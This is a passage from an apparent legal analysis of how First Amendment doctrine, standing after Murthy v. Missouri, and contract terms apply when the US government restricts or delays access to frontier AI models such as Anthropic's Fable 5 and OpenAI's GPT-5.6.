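Later in July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model's answers should be accurate and indicate uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers should not deliberately build partisan judgments into the answers, unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. The order's main example of an ideology to keep out is diversity, equity and inclusion.

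New contracts must require compliance with these principles. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke the terms and did not fix the problem in time, the vendor pays to remove the model. Vendors can show compliance by disclosing documents such as the standing instructions they give the model. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued the guidance behind the Energy Department's clause.

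A law that imposed the same rule on models sold to the public would almost certainly be unconstitutional, since it disfavours a named set of views. The government has more freedom when it spends its own money. In Rust v. Sullivan (1991), the Supreme Court let it fund family planning clinics on the condition that they not counsel patients about abortion within the funded programme. But in 2013 the Court struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight HIV had to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the rule controlled what the groups said on their own account.

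The order is probably lawful as long as it governs only the models that agencies buy. But a developer may sell much the same model to the government and the public. Tillipman's example of accessible technology, where suppliers found it cheaper to make one compliant product than two, suggests that a federal preference about opinions could end up in the chatbots everyone uses. A user who objected to the result would have to show that the government caused it, and the developer could reply that it was only avoiding the cost of a second version.

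### Limits on who may use a model

Neither the June directive nor the GPT-5.6 request concerned opinions, which makes them the hardest kind of pressure to challenge as censorship. SpeechMap, a project that tracks what chatbots refuse to discuss, sees this as a gap in the law. In an essay written with the help of an Anthropic model, it argues that courts look for pressure aimed at expression, while everyone's concern in June was hacking. It responds that licensing laws once controlled printing presses but left people free to talk, and lawyers still came to see those laws as censorship.

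The analogy fits people who write with AI well, but there is little evidence so far that they have been harmed. SpeechMap's own early tests of Fable 5 after its return found changes in only a small fraction of prompts. The analogy fits less well for a company that wants a model to search its code for flaws.

The government's advantage depends on disregarding everything about the users except the security risk they pose. If officials chose trusted partners for their politics, as Conner worried they could, a court would treat the list as viewpoint discrimination. Nobody has shown that they do, but the list is secret, and First Amendment law can address secret discretion without proof of abuse.

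### Model review as a prior restraint

Courts are more suspicious of a prior restraint than of a punishment after publication. The Nixon administration tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers in 1971, but the Supreme Court refused to block publication. The test that courts took from the case is whether publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In 1979 a federal judge blocked a magazine, The Progressive, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another newspaper published the information.

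A licensing system is a milder form of prior restraint, and it can be lawful if it has adequate procedural safeguards. In the 1960s, Ronald Freedman, who ran a Baltimore cinema, showed a film without submitting it to Maryland's censors, who admitted they would have approved it. In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the system had too few safeguards. A censor must decide within a short, fixed time, and then either grant the licence or go to court and prove that the film is not protected. The court must rule promptly. Other cases also require clear standards for officials, because unlimited discretion over licences leads people to censor themselves and makes abuse harder to detect.

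The Ninth Circuit found in Bernstein that the encryption rules failed on these grounds. The review that Trump's June 2026 order set up has some of the same gaps.

| Safeguard | Encryption licences in the 1990s | Review of frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Clear standard | Officials asked whether an export was consistent with national security and foreign policy. | The benchmark is classified and the framework is unpublished. |
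| Short deadline | 90 days, but no limit once officials referred a case to the president. | Up to 30 days of government access, but no limit on the trusted partners' stage. |
| Prompt court review | None. | None. The order creates no enforceable rights. |
| Burden on the government | The applicant could not publish until officials agreed. | Officials need not justify a request. |

The government could reply that a voluntary review is not a licence, although the Center for American Progress and others call the system de facto licensing. Rhode Island's commission in Bantam Books had no formal power to ban books either, but the case rebuts this reply only if officials coerced the developer. The government could also reply that a security review does not judge content. In Thomas v. Chicago Park District (2002), which concerned permits for park events, the Supreme Court held that a content-neutral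 permit system does not need Freedman's safeguards, though it does need adequate standards. Mark and Scher expect a licensing system for models to mix content-based and content-neutral rules, because officials test a model largely by reading what it writes. If they are right, a legislature would be wise to include the safeguards anyway.

In practice, this would mean publishing the threshold and giving officials a set number of days. To hold a model back for longer, they would have to persuade a judge that it was dangerous, perhaps in a closed hearing. If they missed the deadline, the developer could release it. However, a judge might need longer than that to understand a model's hacking ability. Mistakenly allowing the release of open weights would also be permanent, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. The risk is smaller for a model that stays on the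 developer's servers, since the developer can switch it off, as Anthropic did within hours in June.

The deadlines need not be very short. In a 1971 case about obscene photographs that customs officers had seized from a traveller, the Supreme Court gave the government 14 days to go to court and the court 60 days to decide. A lawful licensing system might have delayed GPT-5.6 for the same 13 days, but officials who wanted more time would have had to justify the delay to a judge.

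## Who can sue: standing after Murthy v. Missouri

A federal court can decide whether a restriction on a model violates the First Amendment only if someone with standing sues. The developer nearly always has standing, but it has the most reasons to stay out of court. Its users may be more willing to sue, but under Murthy v. Missouri they must show that the company restricted them because of what officials did, and that an order against those officials would probably help.

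### The suit over social media posts

In May 2022 Missouri and Louisiana sued dozens of federal officials and agencies in a Louisiana federal court. Five social media users joined them that August: three doctors, the healthcare activist Jill Hines, and Jim Hoft, who runs a news website. The users said that platforms such as Facebook and Twitter had removed or demoted their posts about COVID-19 or elections, but they sued only the government, which they held responsible.

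According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), White House staff repeatedly questioned Facebook in 2021 and pushed it to suppress certain posts about vaccines. One of them, annoyed about a post that Facebook had left up, wrote that "last time we did this dance, it ended in an insurrection". Another told the company that officials had been "considering our options on what to do about it". White House spokespeople publicly raised possible changes to antitrust law and to Section 230, the statute that shields platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post.

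Judge Terry Doughty let the plaintiffs collect a large body of evidence, and on 4 July 2023 he issued an injunction barring several agencies and scores of officials from "urging, encouraging, pressuring, or inducing in any manner" the removal of protected posts. The Fifth Circuit narrowed this to a ban on coercing or significantly encouraging the platforms, and kept it in place against the White House, the Surgeon General's office, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA. But it did not limit the order to the plaintiffs' own platforms or topics, because it thought the officials' conduct affected every social media user.

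The Supreme Court suspended the injunction that October and reversed it in June 2024 by six votes to three. The law blog The Volokh Conspiracy noted that the majority included three conservative and three liberal justices.

### Why six justices found no standing

The plaintiffs objected to what the platforms had done, but the order they wanted would have bound only government officials. Courts usually cannot remedy harm that comes from the independent choice of someone who is not in the case. In 1976, for instance, poor patients challenged a tax ruling that they said encouraged hospitals to refuse them treatment. The Supreme Court held that they lacked standing because the hospitals might have refused them anyway.

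The Murthy plaintiffs also wanted to prevent future censorship. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that they therefore had to show a substantial risk that, in the near future, at least one platform would restrict at least one plaintiff's speech in response to actions by at least one of the officials they had sued. She called that "a tall order" on the evidence they had.

Barrett's first objection was that the platforms had their own reasons to moderate. Facebook had fact-checked misleading claims about elections since 2016 and later removed false ones about vaccines. It announced that it was expanding its COVID-19 rules in early February 2021, before White House officials began communicating with it. Even after that, platforms told officials several times that posts the officials had flagged broke no rules. Barrett accepted that officials had played a part in some decisions, but she faulted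 the Fifth Circuit for attributing every decision at least partly to them.

Each plaintiff therefore had to connect a particular restriction to a particular official. Barrett wanted evidence that the official had pressed a particular platform about a particular topic before that platform suppressed the plaintiff's posts on it. Most of the plaintiffs' links broke somewhere:

- The doctors complained about Twitter and LinkedIn, but cited messages between the White House and Facebook.
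- Hoft blamed the FBI, whose warnings had led some platforms to ban hacked material. His own declaration said that Twitter had acted under a different rule, against posting intimate images without consent.
- The states relied on one Louisiana legislator's post about children and the vaccine, and never said when Facebook had acted against it.
- Hines made the best showing, but Facebook had begun to restrict her before almost all of its contacts with the White House and the CDC.

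Barrett also thought many of Doughty's factual findings were clearly wrong. For example, Doughty found that the White House had sent Twitter so many censorship demands that the company built a faster way to handle them. The evidence he cited was about an account impersonating President Biden's granddaughter, not COVID-19.

Even a proven link to past censorship would not have given the plaintiffs standing to seek an injunction. Barrett was willing to assume that Hines could trace some of her restrictions to federal officials, but the officials' frequent messages to the platforms in 2021 had considerably subsided by the time she sued in 2022, so the prospect of more government-induced censorship was only conjecture. Barrett noted that traceability for past harm would have decided the matter if the plaintiffs had asked for compensation, though damages claims against federal officials face other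 obstacles.

The plaintiffs answered that the harm was continuing. They said they now censored themselves, but Barrett replied that people cannot create standing by acting on their own fears. They also said that platforms were still enforcing rules they had adopted under pressure. Even if so, an injunction against officials would not have changed the rules, and the platforms would probably have kept enforcing them, as they had while the government wound down its pandemic response. The harm was therefore not redressable, which would also be a problem for any plaintiff who sued after the pressure had stopped.

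Finally, the plaintiffs claimed a right to hear what others would have posted. Barrett called this theory "startlingly broad" because it would let any user sue over the censorship of any other user. She wrote that a listener needs a concrete, specific connection to the speaker. She cited Kleindienst v. Mandel (1972), in which the government refused entry to a Belgian Marxist whom American professors had invited to speak. The Murthy plaintiffs could not name a post they had missed or say how missing it had hurt them.

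The Murthy plaintiffs had to make a clear showing that they were likely to have standing, because they sought a preliminary injunction and had already gathered evidence. At the start of a case, plausible allegations are enough. A user suing over an AI model could therefore survive a motion to dismiss with less than Hines had, but still fail to get an injunction in time to matter.

### The dissent and the critics

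Justice Samuel Alito dissented, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch. He concentrated on Hines and Facebook, since one plaintiff with standing is enough to keep a claim alive. He thought Facebook had strong reasons to please the White House because it relied on Section 230, was exposed to antitrust suits, and wanted American help in a dispute with Europe over data transfers. In his view, a company in that position would predictably tighten its rules when officials pressed it, and those rules affected Hines, among others.

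Alito accused the majority of letting the campaign stand as "an attractive model for future officials". He thought the pressure on Facebook was subtler than the pressure in NRA v. Vullo, decided a few weeks earlier, but no less coercive. He warned that officials who read the two rulings together would learn that they could get away with coercion if it was sophisticated enough.

Others made the same complaint, including Sperry (2024), who wrote in *What Does Murthy v Missouri Mean for Online Speech?* on the day of the decision that challenging "backdoor censorship just got a lot harder".

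They have a point, because careful officials do not create the kind of evidence Barrett asked for. An official who names a person and demands action leaves evidence of the date and the target, but one who keeps asking about a company's policy and mentions options may get the same result without leaving any link to a particular user. The plaintiffs in Murthy had obtained internal emails that most people could never get, and they still lost.

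The majority's concern was also reasonable. If a general atmosphere of pressure gave every affected user standing, judges would have to supervise years of conversations between dozens of officials and several companies about many subjects, including conversations the companies had asked for. The ruling probably makes it harder to sue officials who send many messages, as well as those who are subtle, because a plaintiff can more easily trace an injury to one blunt phone call about one person than to a thousand friendly emails about misinformation.

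The NRA did not have this problem in Vullo because it knew which regulator it was accusing and three insurers had formally promised her department not to provide NRA-endorsed policies.

### How Murthy ended

The Supreme Court sent the case back to Doughty, who could have allowed the plaintiffs to look for better evidence. After the 2024 election, the Trump administration took over the defense. President Trump agreed with the plaintiffs, and his solicitor general, D. John Sauer, had been among Louisiana's lawyers in the Supreme Court. The Justice Department stopped defending the Biden administration's actions, according to Lawfare, and the parties settled in late March 2026. Doughty approved the settlement on 25 March, ending four years of litigation, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends* (2026).

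The settlement was a consent decree, an agreement that a court can enforce like an order, and it is much narrower than Doughty's injunction. For ten years it bars the Surgeon General's office, the CDC and CISA from threatening five platforms into suppressing protected speech, according to Particle News' *Judge approves 10 year decree curbing federal pressure on social media*. It protects only the individual plaintiffs' accounts and the official accounts of the two states. Agencies may still tell a platform that a post is wrong as long as they don't threaten it. The decree does not cover the White House or the FBI, although the White House sent the most aggressive messages in the record.

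Both sides of the settlement wanted it to condemn the previous administration. The *Consent Decree* from the US District Court for the Western District of Louisiana begins with Trump's statement that his predecessors had "trampled free speech rights". In its announcement, the Justice Department (2026) cited the Louisiana court's finding that officials had likely caused platforms to remove certain plaintiffs. But the Supreme Court had reversed the injunction based on such findings, and nobody later proved them at trial. Lawfare concludes that the case never came close to establishing that a "censorship industrial complex" existed. The decree sets no precedent on standing, because parties who agree to settle do not need a judge to decide whether one of them could sue.

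### Where later plaintiffs succeeded and failed

Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and his group Children's Health Defense had a parallel suit with better evidence on one point, a January 2021 email in which a White House official asked Twitter to remove one of Kennedy's tweets as soon as possible. Doughty ruled after Murthy that Kennedy had standing, but the Fifth Circuit reversed him in November 2024. The government settled that case too in March 2026, when Kennedy was running the department that contains the CDC. In May it settled with Alex Berenson, a writer Twitter had banned in 2021, whose case was then before an appeals court (Justice Department, 2026).

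Angela Reading, a school board member in New Jersey, had lost for a related reason in December 2024. She had criticised a poster at an elementary school on Facebook. An Army officer at a nearby base objected, a local police chief contacted the administrator of the Facebook page, and the post came down. Reading could identify the officials and the post, details that Barrett had found missing in most of Murthy. The Third Circuit still held that she lacked standing to seek an injunction because she had not shown that the officials were likely to intervene again.

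Plaintiffs have done better against the Trump administration's campaign to remove apps and groups that report on Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Kassandra Rosado ran a Facebook group called "ICE Sightings – Chicagoland", and Kreisau Group made Eyes Up, an app for collecting videos of immigration agents. Facebook and Apple removed them in October 2025. Rosado and Kreisau sued Attorney General Pamela Bondi and Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem in February 2026, alleging that the officials had coerced both companies. They did not sue Facebook or Apple, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bondi, Noem Sued for ‘Coercing’ the Suppression of ICE Videos*.

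Judge Jorge Alonso in Chicago granted a preliminary injunction on 17 April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Rosado v. Bondi*. To do so, he had to find that the plaintiffs probably had standing. Their facts fit Barrett's test unusually well, largely because Bondi had announced on X that Facebook had removed a large Chicago group after "outreach" from the Justice Department. Her post identified an official, a platform, a group and the order of events. Meta, Facebook's owner, said that the group had broken its rules on coordinated harm, which is the sort of independent reason that defeated the plaintiffs in Murthy. But in this case it was clear that officials had asked for the particular removal.

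The injury was also ongoing, since the group and the app stayed down. The US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* addresses this by forbidding officials to take any action, "formal or informal", to pressure Facebook to suppress the group "or continue to suppress" it. Facebook can still leave Rosado's group offline, but it can make that decision free of the Justice Department's demand.

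The makers of ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents, filed a similar suit in Washington in December 2025. Bondi had said publicly that her department demanded that Apple remove the app and that Apple complied. For AI users, the Washington case may matter more than the Chicago one, because a suit over a White House request to a developer would probably go to the same court.

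### Legion's suit against the Commerce Department

Legion LegalTech was the first AI customer known to have sued over a government restriction on a model. The San Jose company builds drafting and case-management tools for lawyers. Some of its software developers are Canadians who work from Canada, and the Commerce Department's letter of 12 June 2026 barred them from Anthropic's Fable 5. The company sued in the federal district court in Washington (Legion Legaltech, Corp. v. United States, No. 1:26-cv-02225), according to the Harvard Law Review.

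Legion was integrating Fable 5 into its own products when Anthropic switched the model off. Legion said in its complaint that it had "lost the latest tool at the centre of its development instantaneously", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). It called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", and said that each further day sidelined its engineers and gave competitors a lead it could not reverse. "Existential" may be an exaggeration, since Legion could presumably still use older Anthropic models. But standing does not require a company to be near collapse, and Legion would lose money even if its engineers were idle for only a few days.

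Legion named Lutnick among the defendants. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), it did not sue Anthropic, and it asked for the directive to be set aside and, in the meantime, suspended. The complaint relied on the export-control statute, the Administrative Procedure Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The last of these, the basis for most American sanctions, exempts "informational materials", and Legion argued that the exemption protected Fable 5. The argument would help mainly if the government fell back on its sanctions powers, which Lutnick's letter had not invoked.

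Legion also anticipated the objection that had defeated the plaintiffs in Murthy, that the private company had acted on its own judgment. In a passage quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, its complaint said that "Anthropic took no independent action to restrict Legion's access" and had complied "under threat of enforcement consequences".

No judge decided whether Legion was right. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after the filing, Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, and Legion dropped the suit in July. Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, reported the dismissal in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). One of its lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", a question the government never had to answer in court. By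 dropping the case, Legion also avoided a fight over whether it was moot, which it had little reason to pay for once it could use Fable 5 again.

### What a formal order changes

A formal order makes traceability easier to show because it removes most or all of the third party's choice. Even formal advice can be enough. In Bennett v. Spear, the government argued that the Bureau of Reclamation, not the agency advising it, would decide how much water the ranchers got. The Supreme Court said that an agency can cause an injury through its "determinative or coercive effect" on someone else, even if it does not take the last step.

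A regulated company's customers and suppliers can use the same reasoning. In Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA (2025), fuel producers challenged federal approval of California rules that required carmakers to sell more electric vehicles. Defenders of the rules argued that carmakers would now build those vehicles anyway, so striking down the rules would not increase petrol sales. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for seven justices, asked why anyone was defending the rules if they made no difference.

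Export licences work similarly. A Lawfare article on the Trump administration's deals with chipmakers, which let them export to China in return for a share of the revenue, argues that anyone the licences injure can trace the injury to the deals, including American customers who have to wait longer or pay more for their chips. Their complaint is very similar to that of an AI user who waits for a model, since both delays follow from the government's dealings with a supplier, but only the chip buyers can point to a licence.

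### A firm with foreign staff

A firm in Legion's position that sues in the last week of June 2026 has a clear injury, since it paid for a model it cannot use. Traceability is equally clear for its Canadian developers, because the letter barred them specifically and Lutnick threatened Anthropic with penalties for giving them access.

The government could point out, correctly, that the letter did not bar the firm's American staff, who lost access only because Anthropic could not check nationalities. The firm can probably answer this with Bennett, because switching the model off for everyone was a predictable response to an order that took effect at once. The firm also has evidence that Hines lacked. By the officials' own account, they had asked Anthropic to withdraw the model earlier that day and Anthropic had not done so. That refusal led to the directive, but it would also have been the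 customers' best evidence in court that the order caused Anthropic to withdraw the model.

Redressability depends on whether Anthropic would have restored the model after a court set the letter aside. Anthropic publicly objected to the directive, had a strong commercial reason to resume sales, and restored Fable 5 the day after Lutnick withdrew the controls. If the plaintiff firm had waited until August to sue, it would have needed evidence that Commerce was likely to restrict another model it used.

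### A company left off the GPT-5.6 list

An American security company that OpenAI left out of the preview has the same disadvantage as the plaintiffs in Murthy because it has no government order to cite. But its evidence is considerably better than theirs.

The security company can probably show an injury if it asked for access to the new model. Around 20 companies had the model, and any competitors among them could find and fix flaws with a better tool. When the government puts up a barrier that makes it harder for some businesses to compete for a benefit, the Supreme Court has treated the unequal chance as the injury, so a business does not have to prove it would have won the benefit. The Court took this view in 1993, when a group of contractors challenged a Florida city's quota for minority-owned firms. To use this argument, the security company would have to show that officials controlled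 which companies got access and that it was ready to join them. A company that never applied would have trouble showing either.

Traceability depends on what OpenAI would have done without the request. OpenAI said publicly that the government had asked for the limited release, and it gave no other reason for withholding the model from everyone else. Altman's memo about customer-by-customer approval supports that account. In Murthy, the platforms had begun restricting the plaintiffs before hearing from officials, whereas OpenAI's limits followed the request and ended two days after the company reportedly got the go-ahead.

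The government would answer that OpenAI made its own decision. In a statement quoted by Mayer Brown, the company called the preview "the strongest path to broader availability". This suggests that OpenAI thought a full launch depended on officials, but it could also mean that the company was weighing its business options. The government could add that OpenAI has since staggered a release and withheld another model on its own judgment. Government officials have also denied having any control over the launch, whereas Bondi took credit for the removals in her case.

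Kavanaugh's question would be useful here, because officials had no need to ask OpenAI to limit the model to 20 companies if it was going to do so anyway. But even a judge who accepted that argument would have decided only that the request caused the delay. Lawful persuasion can also cause a company to act, so the security company could have standing and still lose.

The company must also connect the general limit to its own exclusion. OpenAI chose its preview partners and told the government who they were. If OpenAI would have left the company out of any staggered launch, the company has to argue that without the government's involvement there would have been no staggered launch. If officials struck its name off a list, the link is direct, but only OpenAI and the White House would know. CNBC reported in July that officials had begun to do some of the choosing themselves. The more of it they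 do, the easier it is for an excluded company to trace its exclusion to them.

Redressability is the weakest part of the excluded company's case for standing. During those 13 days, a court could have ordered officials to stop pressing OpenAI, and OpenAI would probably have opened the model, but no court was likely to rule that fast. After 9 July, the company would need to show a substantial risk that officials would keep it from a later model. OpenAI's work with the administration on a repeatable process helps show that risk, and a second exclusion would too. But because the August framework is unpublished, the company cannot readily say which official would be responsible or which developer's model it would be denied.

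### A subscriber who waited

An ordinary ChatGPT subscriber who got GPT-5.6 on 9 July has the same evidence about OpenAI's reasons but much less to complain about. Subscribers kept the older model in the meantime, and they had paid for a service whose models OpenAI chooses, so they would need a term promising a new one by a certain date. A subscriber who lost paid work because of the delay would have a real injury but would have to prove it. Merely wanting the model sooner is close to the general interest in other people's speech that Barrett rejected, although a paying customer who wants one named model from one company has a more specific connection than a general reader of social media.

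Suing afterwards would fail in any case. In Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment (1998), an environmental group sued a company that had filed its hazardous chemical reports years late but had caught up before the suit. The Supreme Court held that the group had no standing because nothing it asked for would make up for the lateness. The exceptions that sometimes save a moot case do not help someone who first sues after the harm has ended.

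| Plaintiff | Injury | Traceability | Redressability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm with Canadian staff, suing in June over Fable 5 | Clear. It lost a model it had paid for. | Strong. Anthropic refused a request, then obeyed an order. | Strong while the controls lasted. Anthropic wanted to restore access. |
| US company left off the GPT-5.6 list | Probably enough if it had asked for access and competitors had the model. | Arguable. OpenAI cited the request, but chose its own partners. | Possible for 13 days. Later, it must show a risk of another exclusion. |
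| Subscriber who got GPT-5.6 on 9 July | Weak without a provable loss. | Arguable, on the same evidence. | Fails. No order can undo the delay. |

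## What users who lose access can claim, and from whom

A user with standing to sue still needs a legal claim, either against the developer that withdrew or withheld the model or against the government that ordered or asked it to do so.

### Who bears the loss

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic described Fable 5 as a commercial model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The company had more than 300,000 business customers in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*. These figures are a poor measure of the damage, because Fable 5 was three days old and most people could go back to the Claude model they had used the week before.

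The loss fell mainly on the few customers, such as Legion LegalTech, that had already built something on the new model and had to do work to switch back. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check their promises to their own customers, their data rules and any need to revalidate before sending work to a substitute. The law firm Steptoe concluded that a business should not let anything critical depend on one model. That is sensible advice, but it means customers pay for a second supplier because the government may act without warning.

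The order named only foreign nationals. Under the export rules, the term excludes citizens and lawful permanent residents, as the Harvard Law Review notes. The order therefore barred an engineer in California on a temporary work visa, but not a colleague with a green card. Steptoe pointed out that global firms might have to assign access to tools by citizenship rather than by job.

Allied countries had no say in the order. Two days after it, the London law firm Mishcon de Reya wrote in *Who pulls the plug* (2026) that Washington could withdraw a commercial AI system from every non-US user at a few hours' notice, and that no British model could replace it. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, European leaders met Trump and Amodei at the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains that month but did not discuss the directive. RUSI also worries about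 the outside researchers who test models for safety. Some do not know what kind of access they have, and they will need more as models improve.

Smaller developers lost influence more than access, since most had no say in the August framework. RUSI expects trusted-partner status to have commercial value, so firms without it may lose business to firms that have it.

A business that loses access to a model can bring a claim much more easily than one that gets a model late. A business that lost Fable 5 could point to a contract, a product that had worked and the hour it stopped. A business that got GPT-5.6 thirteen days after its competitors had never had the model before, and had probably not been promised it by any date. The delay could still cause the larger loss, for instance if attackers used a flaw that the new model would have found in time.

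### Why the Constitution rarely binds the developer

A user who accuses a developer of censorship has to show state action. The leading case is Blum v. Yaretsky (1982), and courts also apply its test in suits against companies. Patients in New York nursing homes sued state officials because the homes had decided to move them to cheaper care without a proper hearing. The state regulated the homes and paid the medical bills of more than 90% of the patients, but the Supreme Court held that the decisions were private because doctors and administrators had made them on medical grounds. Approving a private decision did not make the state responsible for it. The state would be responsible only if it had used coercive power or had encouraged the decision so strongly that the law must treat the choice as the state's own.

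Blum suggests that if OpenAI drew up the GPT-5.6 list and officials approved it name by name, leaving a company off was still OpenAI's choice, which would weaken that company's claim. If officials struck the company's name off, the exclusion looks like the government's decision.

Social media users have often tried this argument and nearly always lost. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit ruled for Meta against Children's Health Defense, the group linked to Robert F. Kennedy Jr., although Meta had been in contact with federal officials about vaccine posts. Meta had its own reasons for its policy, and the judges did not think a company gave up its right to a view because the government shared it. An AI developer that restricts access because it worries about hacking could raise the same defense.

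A better precedent for users is Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association (1989). Federal rules allowed railways to carry out certain drug tests on their staff but did not require them. The Supreme Court still applied the Constitution to those tests, because the government had removed the legal obstacles to them and made clear that it wanted both the tests and a share of the results. Officials have also made clear that they want early access to frontier models. But the rules in Skinner were published regulations that overrode the railways' agreements with their unions, and nothing known about the August framework overrides anyone's contract.

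The order of 12 June was plainly coercive, but it probably did not make Anthropic legally responsible for the result. In Sutton v. Providence St. Joseph Medical Center (1999), a hospital refused to hire a man who would not give his Social Security number, and said that federal law required it to ask. The Ninth Circuit held that a private employer does not become a government actor just by obeying the government. Sutton involved a law that applied to every employer, whereas Lutnick wrote to one company. Still, it would be odd to hold Anthropic responsible for a restriction it had refused to adopt voluntarily.

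Proving state action would not bring the user any money either. The main federal statute for suing over constitutional violations, Section 1983, covers people who act under state law, not federal law. In Correctional Services Corp. v. Malesko (2001), the Supreme Court refused to allow constitutional damages claims against a private company that ran a halfway house for the federal prison system.

### What the contracts allow

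A contract claim looks more promising, because many users pay. Legion, for example, claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, but the standard terms heavily qualify such rights. The table compares Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), its *Commercial Terms of Service* as posted in November 2026, OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) for individuals, and the May 2025 version of its services agreement for businesses.

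| Terms | When the developer may suspend access | Is a government request listed? | Limit on what it pays | Where disputes go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, individuals | At any time, without notice | Yes | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is more | Courts in San Francisco |
| Anthropic, businesses | If it reasonably believes the law prohibits the service, or for risks to the service, misuse or a sharp rise in costs | No | 12 months' fees, but nothing for losses from a suspension | Arbitration |
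| OpenAI, individuals | To comply with the law, for breach, or if the use could cause harm | No | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is more | Arbitration, unless the user opts out in time |
| OpenAI, businesses (2025) | If the law requires it, for breach, or in a security emergency | No | 12 months' fees, with exceptions such as gross negligence | Arbitration |

All four sets of terms let the developer obey an order like the one in June, but only Anthropic's terms for individuals expressly let the company comply with "governmental, court, and law enforcement requests or requirements". Under its business terms, Anthropic can end a contract for any reason with 30 days' notice, but it can suspend a customer immediately only on one of the listed grounds.

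The telecommunications company that Anthropic cut off from Mythos in the spring, at officials' request, might have had a good claim for breach of contract if it was on the standard terms. Anthropic would have had to argue that the customer posed a risk to its services or that continuing was illegal, and an official's suspicion does not obviously satisfy either ground. The company could not have recovered lost profits, which the standard terms exclude. It may instead have signed a separate agreement, as early partners often do.

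Anthropic might then have relied on the defence in Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas (1976). An airline had sued over jets that arrived late during the Vietnam War, and the manufacturer blamed officials who had informally pressed it to put military orders first. A federal appeals court threw out a jury award of more than $24 million, holding that informal pressure could excuse the delay because officials could have used the Defense Production Act to compel the company if it refused. The rule suits a developer that gives in to the threat of an export control, but it would protect the developer less well if officials had no power to order what they asked for.

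To use this defence, the developer has to prove what officials said to it, so a customer's contract claim could bring out the evidence missing from any suit against the government. But three of the four sets of terms require arbitration, which is normally private, and a developer that wants good relations with the federal government has a strong incentive to settle before that evidence comes out.

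### What users received in June 2026

Anthropic gave its users no warning because the order took effect at once. That evening it told them which models were affected and that the government had cited national security. It said it believed the government was concerned about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but that Lutnick's letter gave no specific details. It also apologised and said it was trying to restore access. That was a fairly full explanation for a company with a few hours to act, but it came from the party that disagreed with the decision.

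Subscribers who had upgraded after 9 June could also get a partial refund if they cancelled, according to Happy Mag's *A Four-Day Fable*. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), citing Forbes, reported that the offer covered upgrades made between 9 and 14 June and required cancellation by 20 June. Payments to Anthropic are normally non-refundable unless its terms or the law provide otherwise, according to *Request a refund for a paid Claude plan*. Its terms promise a partial refund when the company ends a subscription, but these subscriptions were still running on other models, so the offer probably went beyond what Anthropic owed.

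The refund did not compensate anyone for a week spent rewriting software. Businesses that pay by usage had no unused subscription to refund, and their losses were wages and missed deadlines. Service agreements do not usually cover suspensions that a government orders, according to Tech Jacks Solutions.

Consumers in the European Union may have a better claim. A 2019 directive on digital services lets them end a contract and recover part of the price if the provider changes the service in a way that more than slightly impairs their use of it. It is unclear whether switching off one model of several counts as such a change, or whether a foreign government's order would excuse the provider.

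### Why damages from the government are nearly out of reach

If a user can show that federal officials violated the First Amendment, an injunction might stop the officials from doing it again, but it would not compensate the user for past losses.

Congress has never passed a general law that lets people sue federal officials for damages over constitutional violations. The Supreme Court allowed such a suit without a statute in Bivens v. Six Unknown Named Agents (1971), over an illegal search, and extended the idea twice, the last time in 1980. In Egbert v. Boule (2022), it ruled out these suits for retaliation against speech. Robert Boule, who ran an inn on the Canadian border, said that Border Patrol agent Erik Egbert threw him to the ground and, when he complained, retaliated by reporting him to other agencies, which led to a tax audit. All nine justices agreed that Boule could not sue over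 the retaliation, and the majority said that creating such claims is nearly always a job for Congress.

A user who lost access because a White House official threatened a developer has almost no chance of winning damages from that official, however clear the threat.

State officials are easier to sue, because Section 1983 covers them. The National Rifle Association used it to sue Maria Vullo, but she claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful. The Supreme Court left open whether she had immunity when it ruled for the NRA in 2024, and in July 2025 the Second Circuit held that she did. The court accepted that the law in 2018 already clearly barred officials from coercing a third party to suppress speech. But the earlier cases had mostly concerned businesses that published or carried the speech,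 while Vullo had pressed insurers about insurance. The judges thought a reasonable regulator might not have known that the same rule applied.

The NRA won unanimously on the law but recovered nothing. The Supreme Court's ruling still helps later plaintiffs, since a state insurance regulator who repeated Vullo's alleged conduct today could hardly claim that the law was unclear. An official who pressed an AI developer could still argue that the law on restricting a chatbot's output was unclear, because no appeals court has settled whether that output is speech.

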